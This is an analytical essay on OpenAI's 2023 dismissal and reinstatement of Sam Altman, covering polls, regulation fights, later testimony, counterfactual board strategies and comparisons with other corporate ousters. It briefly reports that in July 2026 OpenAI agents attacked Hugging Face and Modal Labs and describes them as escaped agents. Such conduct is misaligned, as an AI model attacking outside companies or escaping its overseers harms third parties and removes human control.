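The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled American voters before and after the dismissal. In September 2023, 71% thought that AI's potential risks exceeded its potential benefits, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. Two thirds wanted the law to require AI companies to reserve a board seat for government regulators. Most voters therefore already supported having outsiders on these boards two months before OpenAI's outside directors voted to fire Altman.

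On 29 and 30 November, a week after Altman's return, AIPI asked 1,238 registered voters about the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI. AIPI's *New Poll* reports that 59% thought it increased the need for regulation, while 13% thought it reduced the need. If the affair had convinced many people that only cranks cared about AI safety, more of them would presumably have thought it reduced the need for regulation.

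The question was a crude measure, though, because calling something "chaos" invites people to want more rules. A voter could also have wanted regulation because she distrusted Altman or the directors, or because the whole business looked amateurish, without respecting people who warn about catastrophe.

After AIPI described effective accelerationists to voters in the same poll, 65% viewed them unfavourably and 13% favourably. But AIPI told them that the group thinks it important to do "everything possible" to speed up AI, an aim most people would find alarming for any technology. The published findings include no matching question about effective altruists, so they can't show which of the two groups voters liked better.

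AIPI polled people about OpenAI again in 2024, when the company dissolved its Superalignment team. AIPI showed them videos of a new model, GPT-4o, and told them about the team's end, and 52% then had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI, according to AIPI's *Poll*. By comparison, 54% viewed Microsoft favourably and 61% viewed Google favourably. The comparison is weak because AIPI had just told respondents something unflattering about OpenAI, and there is no sign that it told them anything similar about the other two companies.

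A later poll by a different group suggests that the distrust lasted. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,257 likely voters from November 2025, 70% apparently distrusted technology companies to give safety enough priority, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and only 12% trusted them. Demand Progress also campaigns on technology policy, and voters had seen two more years of AI news by then, so the dismissal can account for little of the result.

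These polls can't measure whether the dismissal changed how many people take warnings about AI seriously, which matters most here. That would require asking the same question before and after the dismissal. Even then, a drop of three or four percentage points in public concern could go unnoticed. AIPI gave a margin of error of 3.9 points for its November poll, and the margin for the difference between two polls of that size is about 5.5 points (3.9 × √2). The polls do make it unlikely that the affair produced a large public backlash against regulating AI.

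### The argument for regulation

Toner and McCauley (2024) used their own defeat to argue for regulation in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, which The Economist published on 26 May 2024. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could be a model for how companies might govern themselves. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, with its non-profit in charge. "Unfortunately it didn't work," they wrote, so governments had to start building effective regulation.

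Toner and McCauley argue that if self-governance failed in the most favourable case, it will fail elsewhere. This assumes that OpenAI was the most favourable case and that profit caused the failure. OpenAI's formal rules were about as favourable as any company's, but its dependence on one investor's computers made self-governance harder. The employees' shares and Microsoft's offer did a great deal to defeat the directors, but so did the directors' own mistakes. Toner and McCauley also had an obvious reason to blame the system they worked in.

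Still, they claimed only that self-governance cannot "reliably" withstand the pressure of profit. A critic who thinks more skilful directors would have won is close to conceding this, because a company can't count on having skilful directors. A better argument against regulation is that regulators also make mistakes and face pressure from rich companies. That is true, and the failure of one board doesn't refute it.

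Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) quotes them as saying they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact. They added that the old directors had asked them to join the board, and that Toner and McCauley had given "ample input" to the WilmerHale review. They said the review rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman, and they regretted that Toner kept returning to issues it had examined.

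In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, argued that Taylor and Summers had rebutted a claim nobody had made, since the old board never said it was acting on an immediate danger. He wrote that they had also left out that OpenAI's own summary of the review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, and he thought they had missed the obvious connection between trust and safety.

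Marcus was right about the omission. The claim about Altman's openness is also weak evidence, for a reason a reader gave in a comment on *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a 2024 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The dispute was over what Altman had told the old directors, and a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal will naturally be open with their replacements. But Taylor and Summers could fairly answer that they had to judge Altman by their own dealings with him, and that they had seen no reason to remove him.

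### What lawmakers did with the episode

Policy writers made the argument about self-regulation soon after the crisis, some months before Toner and McCauley did in The Economist. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited the "board turmoil at OpenAI" as evidence of the shortcomings of self-regulation and of private efforts to govern the most powerful AI systems.

The largest American fight over AI safety law in 2024 concerned a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, run by Dan Hendrycks, whom OpenAI's old directors had considered for a board seat. Opponents called the bill's supporters doomers and effective altruists, much as Khosla had described the directors.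 OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

The legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, so the labels did not deter most of its members. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. Technology companies had lobbied him hard, and he would have had reasons to veto the bill even if Altman had never been fired. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the firing had discredited the bill's supporters.

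The same month, Toner testified about AI oversight before a Senate subcommittee. Her part in the failed attempt to remove Altman had evidently not made her unwelcome in Washington, and it may be why the senators wanted to hear from her.

OpenAI's reputation among people who follow AI policy also suffered. According to thezvi's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Altman called for regulation in public while his company quietly lobbied against bills whose provisions largely matched what he had asked for.

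State lawmakers kept passing AI laws. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They were responding to that summer's incidents, but they are unlikely to have signed the letter if they thought the events of 2023 had discredited AI safety.

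### Who was to blame

People who already worried about AI risk argued about how the directors had behaved. In *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, thezvi wrote that Altman's worst offence by far was trying to remove Toner by deceiving other directors, and that this obliged the board to fire him. But he also thought the botched firing had left Altman with practical control of the board.

thezvi gave a good explanation of why the directors' case persuaded so few outsiders. People tend to judge a long list of incidents by the worst one, or even by the most trivial, and miss the pattern. This is roughly what happened when Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her critics argued about whether that launch had been important, and thezvi agreed that by itself it was "not that big a deal". The directors needed to show the pattern all at once, and he could not understand why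 they had not obtained written statements from the two executives who had complained about Altman.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, believed that the directors had meant well and did not deserve to be "hated or ostracized", according to the same post. But he thought Altman's conduct had not been serious enough to justify firing him, though he acknowledged that this had not been obvious at the time. He also argued that once the directors had fired Altman, they owed a clear explanation to everyone with a stake in the company, including many people outside the staff.

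thezvi and Achiam disagreed about whether Altman deserved to go, and that depends on evidence which was mostly secret in 2024. One of thezvi's readers pointed out that Toner and McCauley had given no public proof of "outright lies", and that whatever they had shared in private that weekend had not convinced the people who mattered. That was a reasonable objection then. It is weaker since McCauley and Murati described specific false statements under oath in 2026, though testimony is still not the same as documents, and Altman disputes much of it.

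Both men thought the directors should have explained themselves, and thezvi wrote that "essentially everyone" agreed. Marcus was more interested in the new board. He said he had lost confidence in it, and he wanted OpenAI to dissolve its non-profit if it would not keep its promises. Neither man treated the affair as a reason to worry less about AI, which is unsurprising, since both had been publicly worried for years.

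### The directors and Altman since then

The 2026 testimony helped the directors' reputation for honesty more than for competence. Murati's evidence supported what Toner had been saying about Altman since 2024, but Toner's account showed how badly the directors had prepared for the firing.

Murati's own reputation had suffered among some people. After she left OpenAI and began building her own company, Josh Kushner, whose firm had led the employee share sale, called her. He praised her leadership, then said he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy", according to The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi. Kushner's representative said this account lacked full context. If it is roughly accurate, people in the industry still held the events of November 2023 against her nearly a year later or more, even though she had helped to bring Altman back.

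Summers, who had vouched for Altman in 2024, resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025 after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). His resignation has no bearing on whether he was right about Altman.

Altman's reputation for honesty got worse. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people close to him, often beginning with questions about the week of the dismissal, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported their main finding, that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether he could be trusted with the company or the technology. A board member told them he was "unconstrained by truth", and more than one person volunteered the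 word "sociopathic". The New Yorker also described a tense call after the firing in which the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. He reportedly answered, "I can't change my personality," though he says he does not recall the exchange.

In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus took the investigation as a vindication. It partly was, though he had been making the same case for years and was unlikely to read it any other way. thezvi, who had criticised Altman just as often, was more careful. He thought the article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious, and he noted that the memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei contain no single decisive piece of evidence.

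A month later, Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court whether he was trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so." Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. Asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say so, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Most honest people would answer the second question similarly. He still has his job, and the damage to his reputation has not kept investors away.

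The affair doesn't automatically help people who warn about AI risk either. A person can believe Altman misled his directors and still think fears of catastrophe are overblown. The evidence about his honesty supports Toner and McCauley's account of why they fired him, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

### The letter of July 2026

Warnings about AI risk became more respectable for another reason. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

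In an open letter, frontier lab employees warned of "a real risk" of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they had asked only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

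According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people had signed the statement at launch. They worked at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines, the start-up that Murati founded. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the count had passed 1,200 a day later, and it had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the statement on 2 August. Amodei signed it, as did Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, who had been on opposite sides of the dismissal.

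Altman moved in the same direction. He said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Much of the commentary in November 2023 relied on an opposition between doomers and builders, which is hard to maintain when the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are both talking about slowing down.

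The employees' signatures are good evidence that the affair did no lasting damage to warnings about AI risk inside the companies. They are only weak support for the directors' decision, because the directors had not fired Altman to slow anything down, and the employees were reacting to escaped agents and to the prospect of AI systems that automate AI research. Signing was also far less risky than firing Altman, since the signatories were asking the government to act and were not defying their bosses.

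In 2023, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter against the directors. The 1,324 people who signed the statement were a much smaller share of the staff at their companies. Even if all of them had worked at OpenAI, they would have made up only 29% of its roughly 4,500 employees in 2026, and they were in fact spread over many companies, some of them much larger. Most employees of these companies did not sign, and their reasons could range from disagreement to never having seen the statement.

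## Would the outcome have been better had the board acted differently, or not at all?

The dismissal led to Toner and McCauley losing their seats and made Altman harder to remove. It backfired only if the directors had a better option. They could have left Altman in place, used their votes to change the board around him, put him on leave while outside lawyers investigated, or dismissed him with more preparation. Nobody can test these alternatives, and judging any of them requires guessing how the same few people, mainly Sutskever, Murati and Nadella, would have behaved.

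### Leaving Altman in place

If the directors had done nothing, the board might still have changed. Altman was already trying to remove Toner over her paper, and if Sutskever voted with him, he needed one more vote. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return, argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority. In Gwern's account, Altman would have used it to appoint her replacement and then others, until he had a "full, perpetual board majority".

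Gwern counts Sutskever as a vote for Altman, which is doubtful. Sutskever had at least once supported removing Toner, but he had also wanted Altman gone for at least a year. If Toner had been removed, Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo would still have held three of the five votes, enough to reject any new director and even to dismiss Altman. However, Toner could have lost her seat only if McCauley or D'Angelo had voted against her, and a director who had sided with Altman once might have done so again. So Altman could well have taken control of the board, but he would have needed Sutskever's help each time he filled a seat.

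Altman had also been careless about control of the board earlier. thezvi points out that the board began 2023 with nine members, five of them loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever, and that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. If he had been planning for years to take over the board, that would have been the time to do it.

Sutskever might also have left on his own, since he had reportedly threatened to quit that autumn over Jakub Pachocki's promotion. If he had given up his board seat as well as his job, the three outside directors would have outnumbered Altman and Brockman three to two. The directors could not have counted on this, but waiting might have strengthened their position.

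Keeping Altman would probably not have stopped the commercial pressure. OpenAI would still have needed more money every year, and its leaders would very likely still have proposed a restructuring. Toner and McCauley would have argued against giving up the non-profit's control, and on a deadlocked board they might have blocked the restructuring or got better terms. Their earlier record is less encouraging. All three outside directors were on the board in 2023 when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. David Schizer testified that the non-profit gave up significant value in that deal without properly evaluating what it got in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. But if he is even roughly right, the directors who later stood up to Altman had not been much of an obstacle to Microsoft.

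If the directors had done nothing after hearing from Sutskever and Murati, other executives would have had little reason to bring them complaints. One attempt had already failed. According to New York Times reporting that Willison quoted in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a senior scientist and other researchers went to the board in about 2021 to try to push Altman out, then left and formed Anthropic when they did not succeed.

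McCauley gave a similar defense of the decision to act. She testified that the directors were not confident they were well enough informed to make decisions, and that the "stakes were going to get a lot higher", according to Courthouse News. Schizer said that a board could not accept a chief executive's false claim that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. These are good reasons to do something about Altman's reports to the board, but they don't explain why the board had to fire him that particular week.

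By waiting, the board would have kept the advantage that nobody knew how a dismissal would end. Altman liked to tell people that the board could fire him, and as long as he half believed it, the possibility may have restrained him. The board lost that advantage when he returned as CEO within five days of being fired.

### Using the fourth vote to change the board

Sutskever's vote gave the outside directors a majority for the first time, and they used it to fire Altman. They could have used it to fill the empty seats. Under the 2016 bylaws, four of the six directors could elect new ones by signing a document, just as they could remove them. (The seven-seat cap in that text was evidently no longer in force.)

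Suppose the four directors had elected three outsiders, perhaps two of the safety candidates they had been discussing for months and one person who had run a large business. The board would have had nine members, six of them from outside the company. Removing Altman as a director would then have taken five votes, so the six outsiders could have done it later without Sutskever.

The enlarged board could also have required the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to send its decisions straight to the directors, and OpenAI's general counsel to report to them as well as to Altman. The directors would then have known, without relying on Altman's word, whether the DSB had approved one GPT-4 enhancement or three, and whether the lawyers had really excused GPT-4 Turbo from review.

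Toner partly answered this in an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the directors had already been working "as best we could" on better structures and processes, and that in October two executives told them Altman would not change and there was "no point in giving him feedback". This is a good argument against asking Altman to behave better, but a weaker one against adopting rules that would have gone around him or electing new directors, which he had no power to veto. The earlier attempts also took place before the outside directors had a fourth vote.

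If the board had appointed new directors, including a safety researcher, instead of firing Altman, he would have been furious and might have threatened to resign. But it would have been much harder to persuade employees to walk out over a safety researcher's appointment than over the unexplained firing of a popular boss. Thrive would have had no obvious reason to halt the share sale. If Sutskever had then regretted his vote, as he did within three days of the firing, the new directors would still have been on the board.

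Sutskever might not have agreed to the plan. He thought the board should fire Altman, and he had not broken the deadlock in favour of any of the safety candidates. The candidates would also have had to accept before Altman heard about it, in a small field where people talk. Still, if the plan had leaked or Sutskever had refused, the directors would have been in roughly the same position as before and could still have dismissed Altman.

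Toner could also have offered a smaller bargain, giving up her seat if she could name her successor. Altman's stated objection was to her paper, so he would have had little reason to refuse unless he really wanted control of her vote. Whether he accepted or refused, the directors would have learned something about his motives.

The directors won something by bargaining even with the staff in revolt and their own removal under discussion. According to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), they refused to absolve Altman of wrongdoing and pushed to keep D'Angelo on the board. They could probably have got more by bargaining in October, when they had four votes that Altman didn't know about.

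### An inquiry with Altman on leave

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had come to see second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". If the directors had followed that rule, they would have removed Altman and Brockman from the board on Friday 17 November, put Altman on paid leave, and named a law firm to investigate, with a deadline of perhaps four weeks.

This plan would have suited Murati, who wanted Altman to stay, much better than the one she got. She would have led the company temporarily while it waited for the lawyers, without having to defend a permanent decision she disagreed with. Employees might still have written an angry letter, but fewer would have resigned over a four-week delay.

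Toner objects that Altman would have fought an inquiry as hard as a dismissal. She said the directors were sure that as soon as he had "any inkling" of a move against him he would "pull out all the stops". He could have resigned on the first day and taken up Microsoft's offer, and Brockman would very likely have gone with him. Thrive would probably have paused the share sale, giving employees a financial reason to want the inquiry over quickly and in Altman's favour. A month of uncertainty would also have given other companies time to recruit OpenAI's researchers.

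Outside lawyers might have found evidence the directors did not have. Toner said in the same interview that managers at Loopt, Altman's first start-up, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She was repeating press reports published after OpenAI fired him, and Y Combinator's co-founder denies her similar claim about that company. But a law firm could have called people at both companies and asked Jason Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

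The lawyers would probably not have told the directors that they had to dismiss him. After three months and a review of 30,000 documents, WilmerHale found that his conduct did not mandate removal. So in December the directors would have faced much the same choice as in November, with better evidence and a calmer staff. Altman would most likely have returned under conditions, such as new directors and no board seat for a time. That resembles what happened, but with the large difference that Toner and McCauley would have commissioned the report, read it, and still been on the board to act on it.

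### A better-prepared dismissal

In the last alternative, the directors pursue the same goal but publish a specific example of Altman misleading them, choose a successor who has agreed to defend the decision, and give Microsoft their reasons before the announcement or within hours of it.

The board's handling of Microsoft would have been the easiest of these to improve. Nadella, who never got a full explanation, guessed that jealousy might have been involved, according to The Wealth Advisor. The directors could have told him that Altman had misreported the DSB's approvals, and because the DSB was a joint body, Nadella could have checked this in Microsoft's own records that afternoon. They would have had to act quickly, because within 24 hours Microsoft had a subsidiary ready to employ Altman, as The American Bazaar reported.

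A published example would have helped with the staff too. Toner said that employees with bad experiences of Altman were too scared to speak up once it looked as if he might return. If the directors had made a specific accusation on the first day, those employees could have supported it without being the first to speak.

Finding a successor would have been a problem for this plan. If the directors had asked Murati on Thursday night to defend the dismissal in public, her honest answer would probably have been no, because she did not want Altman gone. They would then have had to stop or find someone else. In the actual search, at least two people refused the job before Shear accepted it. A proper search for a chief executive takes months, and each candidate could have told Altman about the plan.

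This dismissal would have been more likely to hold, but some of the same things would have gone wrong. Brockman, Pachocki and others would probably still have resigned on the Friday, and Altman would still have had wealthy friends. thezvi argues that OpenAI could easily have moved forward with a different chief executive if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. That is probably true, but the directors had to plan for such a threat.

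It is also unclear how much a successful dismissal would have improved safety. A new chief executive would have needed the same computers and investors. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be someone "very good with the way of power", and that choosing among such people is like choosing between politicians. A more honest successor would have given the directors the better information they wanted, but would not necessarily have built AI more slowly.

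### Removals at Uber, Apple and Market Basket

Boards and investors have removed powerful company leaders before, and two of the best-known cases held.

Uber is the closest parallel to the inquiry plan. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described sexual harassment at the company in a blog post. Uber hired the law firm of Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its culture. In June the board adopted his recommendations, and Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive, went on leave, partly to grieve for his mother. A week later five investors with about 40% of the votes demanded his resignation, and he resigned after hours of argument. More than a thousand employees, fewer than one in ten, signed a petition for his return. Kalanick kept his seat on the board and fought with one of those investors for months, but he never ran Uber again.

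In 1985 Apple's board backed its chief executive, John Sculley, against Steve Jobs, the co-founder and chairman, who lost control of the Macintosh division. Jobs owned about 11% of the shares. He resigned in September and took five colleagues with him to start NeXT, another computer company. Apple's other employees stayed, and Jobs did not return until Apple bought NeXT more than a decade later.

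Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, is the case in which the firing failed. Its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, was a grandson of the founders. A rival branch of the family owned 50.5% of the shares and controlled the board, which fired him in June 2014. Warehouse workers stopped deliveries, customers stayed away and the shelves emptied. He returned in August after agreeing to buy out the other branch for more than $1.5 billion.

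| Company | Who held the votes | Whom the staff backed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Investors against Kalanick had about 40% | A minority petitioned for him | The removal held |
| Apple, 1985 | The board backed Sculley | Five people left with Jobs | The removal held |
| Market Basket, 2014 | The rival branch of the family had 50.5% | Most of the staff backed Demoulas | He returned in two months |
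| OpenAI, 2023 | The four directors had four votes of six | Nearly all backed Altman's return | He returned in five days |

Uber's investors had fewer votes than OpenAI's directors but were much more successful. By June 2017, Uber's employees had read four months of bad news about Kalanick, and the people with money were trying to remove him. OpenAI's directors had the votes but neither of these advantages. Their staff had heard nothing against Altman, and Thrive and Microsoft both took his side. In Demoulas's case, the owners had the votes and plenty of money but still lost, because the workers refused to work for anyone else.

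Three famous cases are too few to generalize from, and they differed in other ways too. By Monday, OpenAI's engineers had an offer to move together to Microsoft, while Uber's had no similar option. Most dismissals of founders hold, which is why they never become famous, so the four directors were not foolish to expect theirs to hold. But they could have known beforehand that both the staff and the investors would have a financial reason to side with Altman, which is unusual when a board fires someone.

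### How good did the odds have to be?

A dismissal can be a reasonable decision even if it fails. If a removal that lasts improves safety by G, one that is reversed reduces it by L, and the chance that the removal lasts is p, then the expected value of acting is pG − (1 − p)L. If doing nothing has a value of zero, acting is better when p is greater than L/(G + L).

Suppose, with invented figures, that removing Altman brings a gain of G = 10 if the removal holds and a loss of L = 5 if it fails. If doing nothing has a value of 0, removal is the better choice when its chance of holding is more than L/(G + L) = 5/15, or one third. If doing nothing has a value of −2, because Altman might take over the board, the threshold falls to (L − 2)/(G + L) = 3/15, or one fifth.

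| Belief about the dismissal | G | L | Cost of doing nothing | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new chief executive would help a lot | 10 | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| The same, and Altman may capture the board | 10 | 5 | 2 | 20% |
| A new chief executive would face the same pressures | 3 | 5 | 0 | 63% |
| The same, and Altman may capture the board | 3 | 5 | 2 | 38% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they make clear where people disagree. Someone who doubts that a successor would have behaved very differently would need better odds than the directors ever had to justify the firing, while someone who expected Altman to control the board by Christmas could justify it even with a small chance of success. The directors seem to have thought the odds were good, since Sutskever expected the staff not to mind much. Their decision to act was reasonable given what they believed, but they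 overestimated p.

How much the board could have raised p, the chance of its plan holding, matters more than whether p beat some threshold. Suppose the hurried plan had a 20% chance of holding and a careful one 50%. With a gain (G) of 10 if the plan held and a loss (L) of 5 if it failed, the hurried plan is worth −2 (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5), the same as doing nothing in the second row. The careful plan is worth +2.5.

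The directors objected to more preparation because Altman would find out. Suppose a leak would let him take the board at once, an outcome worth −4, and the careful plan is worth 2.5 without a leak. The careful plan then beats the hurried one, worth −2, unless the chance of a leak is above about 69%, because (1 − 0.69) × 2.5 − 0.69 × 4 is about −2. The directors had good reason to fear a leak, but 69% is a high threshold. They discussed the firing for several weeks with their lawyers and with Sutskever, told Murati the night before, and nobody warned Altman. Talking to more people would have raised the risk, but probably not to 69%.

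### Would OpenAI's collapse have served safety?

The calculation leaves out a third option, which was for the directors to refuse to give way and let the staff leave. Both insiders who had supplied the case against Altman feared this would destroy OpenAI. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported. Sutskever told the court that if he had not reversed himself, "the company would be destroyed", according to the Observer.

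They had each changed sides, and predicting disaster gave them a good way to explain why. Some employees who threatened to leave would also have stayed, to keep their shares, to avoid visa problems, or because they didn't want to work for Microsoft. ChatGPT would have gone on earning money for a while, and a much smaller OpenAI might have survived under Shear. But its head of research had already resigned, Thrive had suspended the share sale, and Microsoft, which ran its computers, was recruiting its staff. "Destroyed" may overstate what would have happened to the company, but perhaps only slightly.

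Toner said in her interview that staff had heard there were two options: either Altman returned immediately with no accountability, or the company ended. She said those "weren't actually the only two options", and that the final outcome was neither. She is right about the outcome, since Altman came back without a board seat and faced an inquiry. It is less clear that the directors had a third option that would have kept them in control, because the settlement was possible as a result of three of them agreeing to leave.

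The argument that a collapse would have helped safety rests mostly on delay. Hundreds of researchers moving to a new employer would have lost months to contracts, new systems and rebuilding code. Governments could have used those months to write rules, and more careful laboratories could have caught up. If the talks with Anthropic had succeeded, OpenAI's models would have passed to a company whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. This is a serious argument if AGI is close and a short delay is very valuable.

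The delay would probably have been short. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran them in its own data centres, and it had estimated that hiring the whole staff would cost about $25 billion. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News. If Microsoft had failed to keep all the researchers, they would have taken what they knew to several competitors instead of one.

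Had OpenAI's staff left, they would no longer have worked under a charity, whoever hired them. Microsoft's directors answer to its shareholders, and Microsoft would have had no cap on investors' profits, no Charter, and no outside directors with the right to dismiss Altman for the sake of the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could not have set conditions in 2025 on a charity's control of research that had already left it. One of the complaints against Altman was that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, so Microsoft's own record on reviews was not reassuring.

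Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the employee letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, Sarkari Forms reported. She said she thought Microsoft was even less likely to be devoted to safety. Campbell was a witness for Musk and had little reason to make Altman look good. Jan Leike had also called on the directors to resign, so some of the people whose work the directors most wanted to protect would probably have gone to Microsoft too.

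Her reasoning looks weaker now than it did that Monday. She left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it had broken up the safety teams, and testified that the new directors lacked the old ones' experience with safety. A year later, the non-profit she had hoped to save gave up direct control of the business. But it still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release, powers it would not have over a Microsoft subsidiary.

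OpenAI's collapse would probably have harmed safety, but not by much. Within a year, most of the same people would have been training the same kind of models on the same computers, with fewer formal limits on what they could release. By Tuesday 21 November, the directors could have gained a delay of some months if they had held out, but they had no sign that any government was ready to use it.
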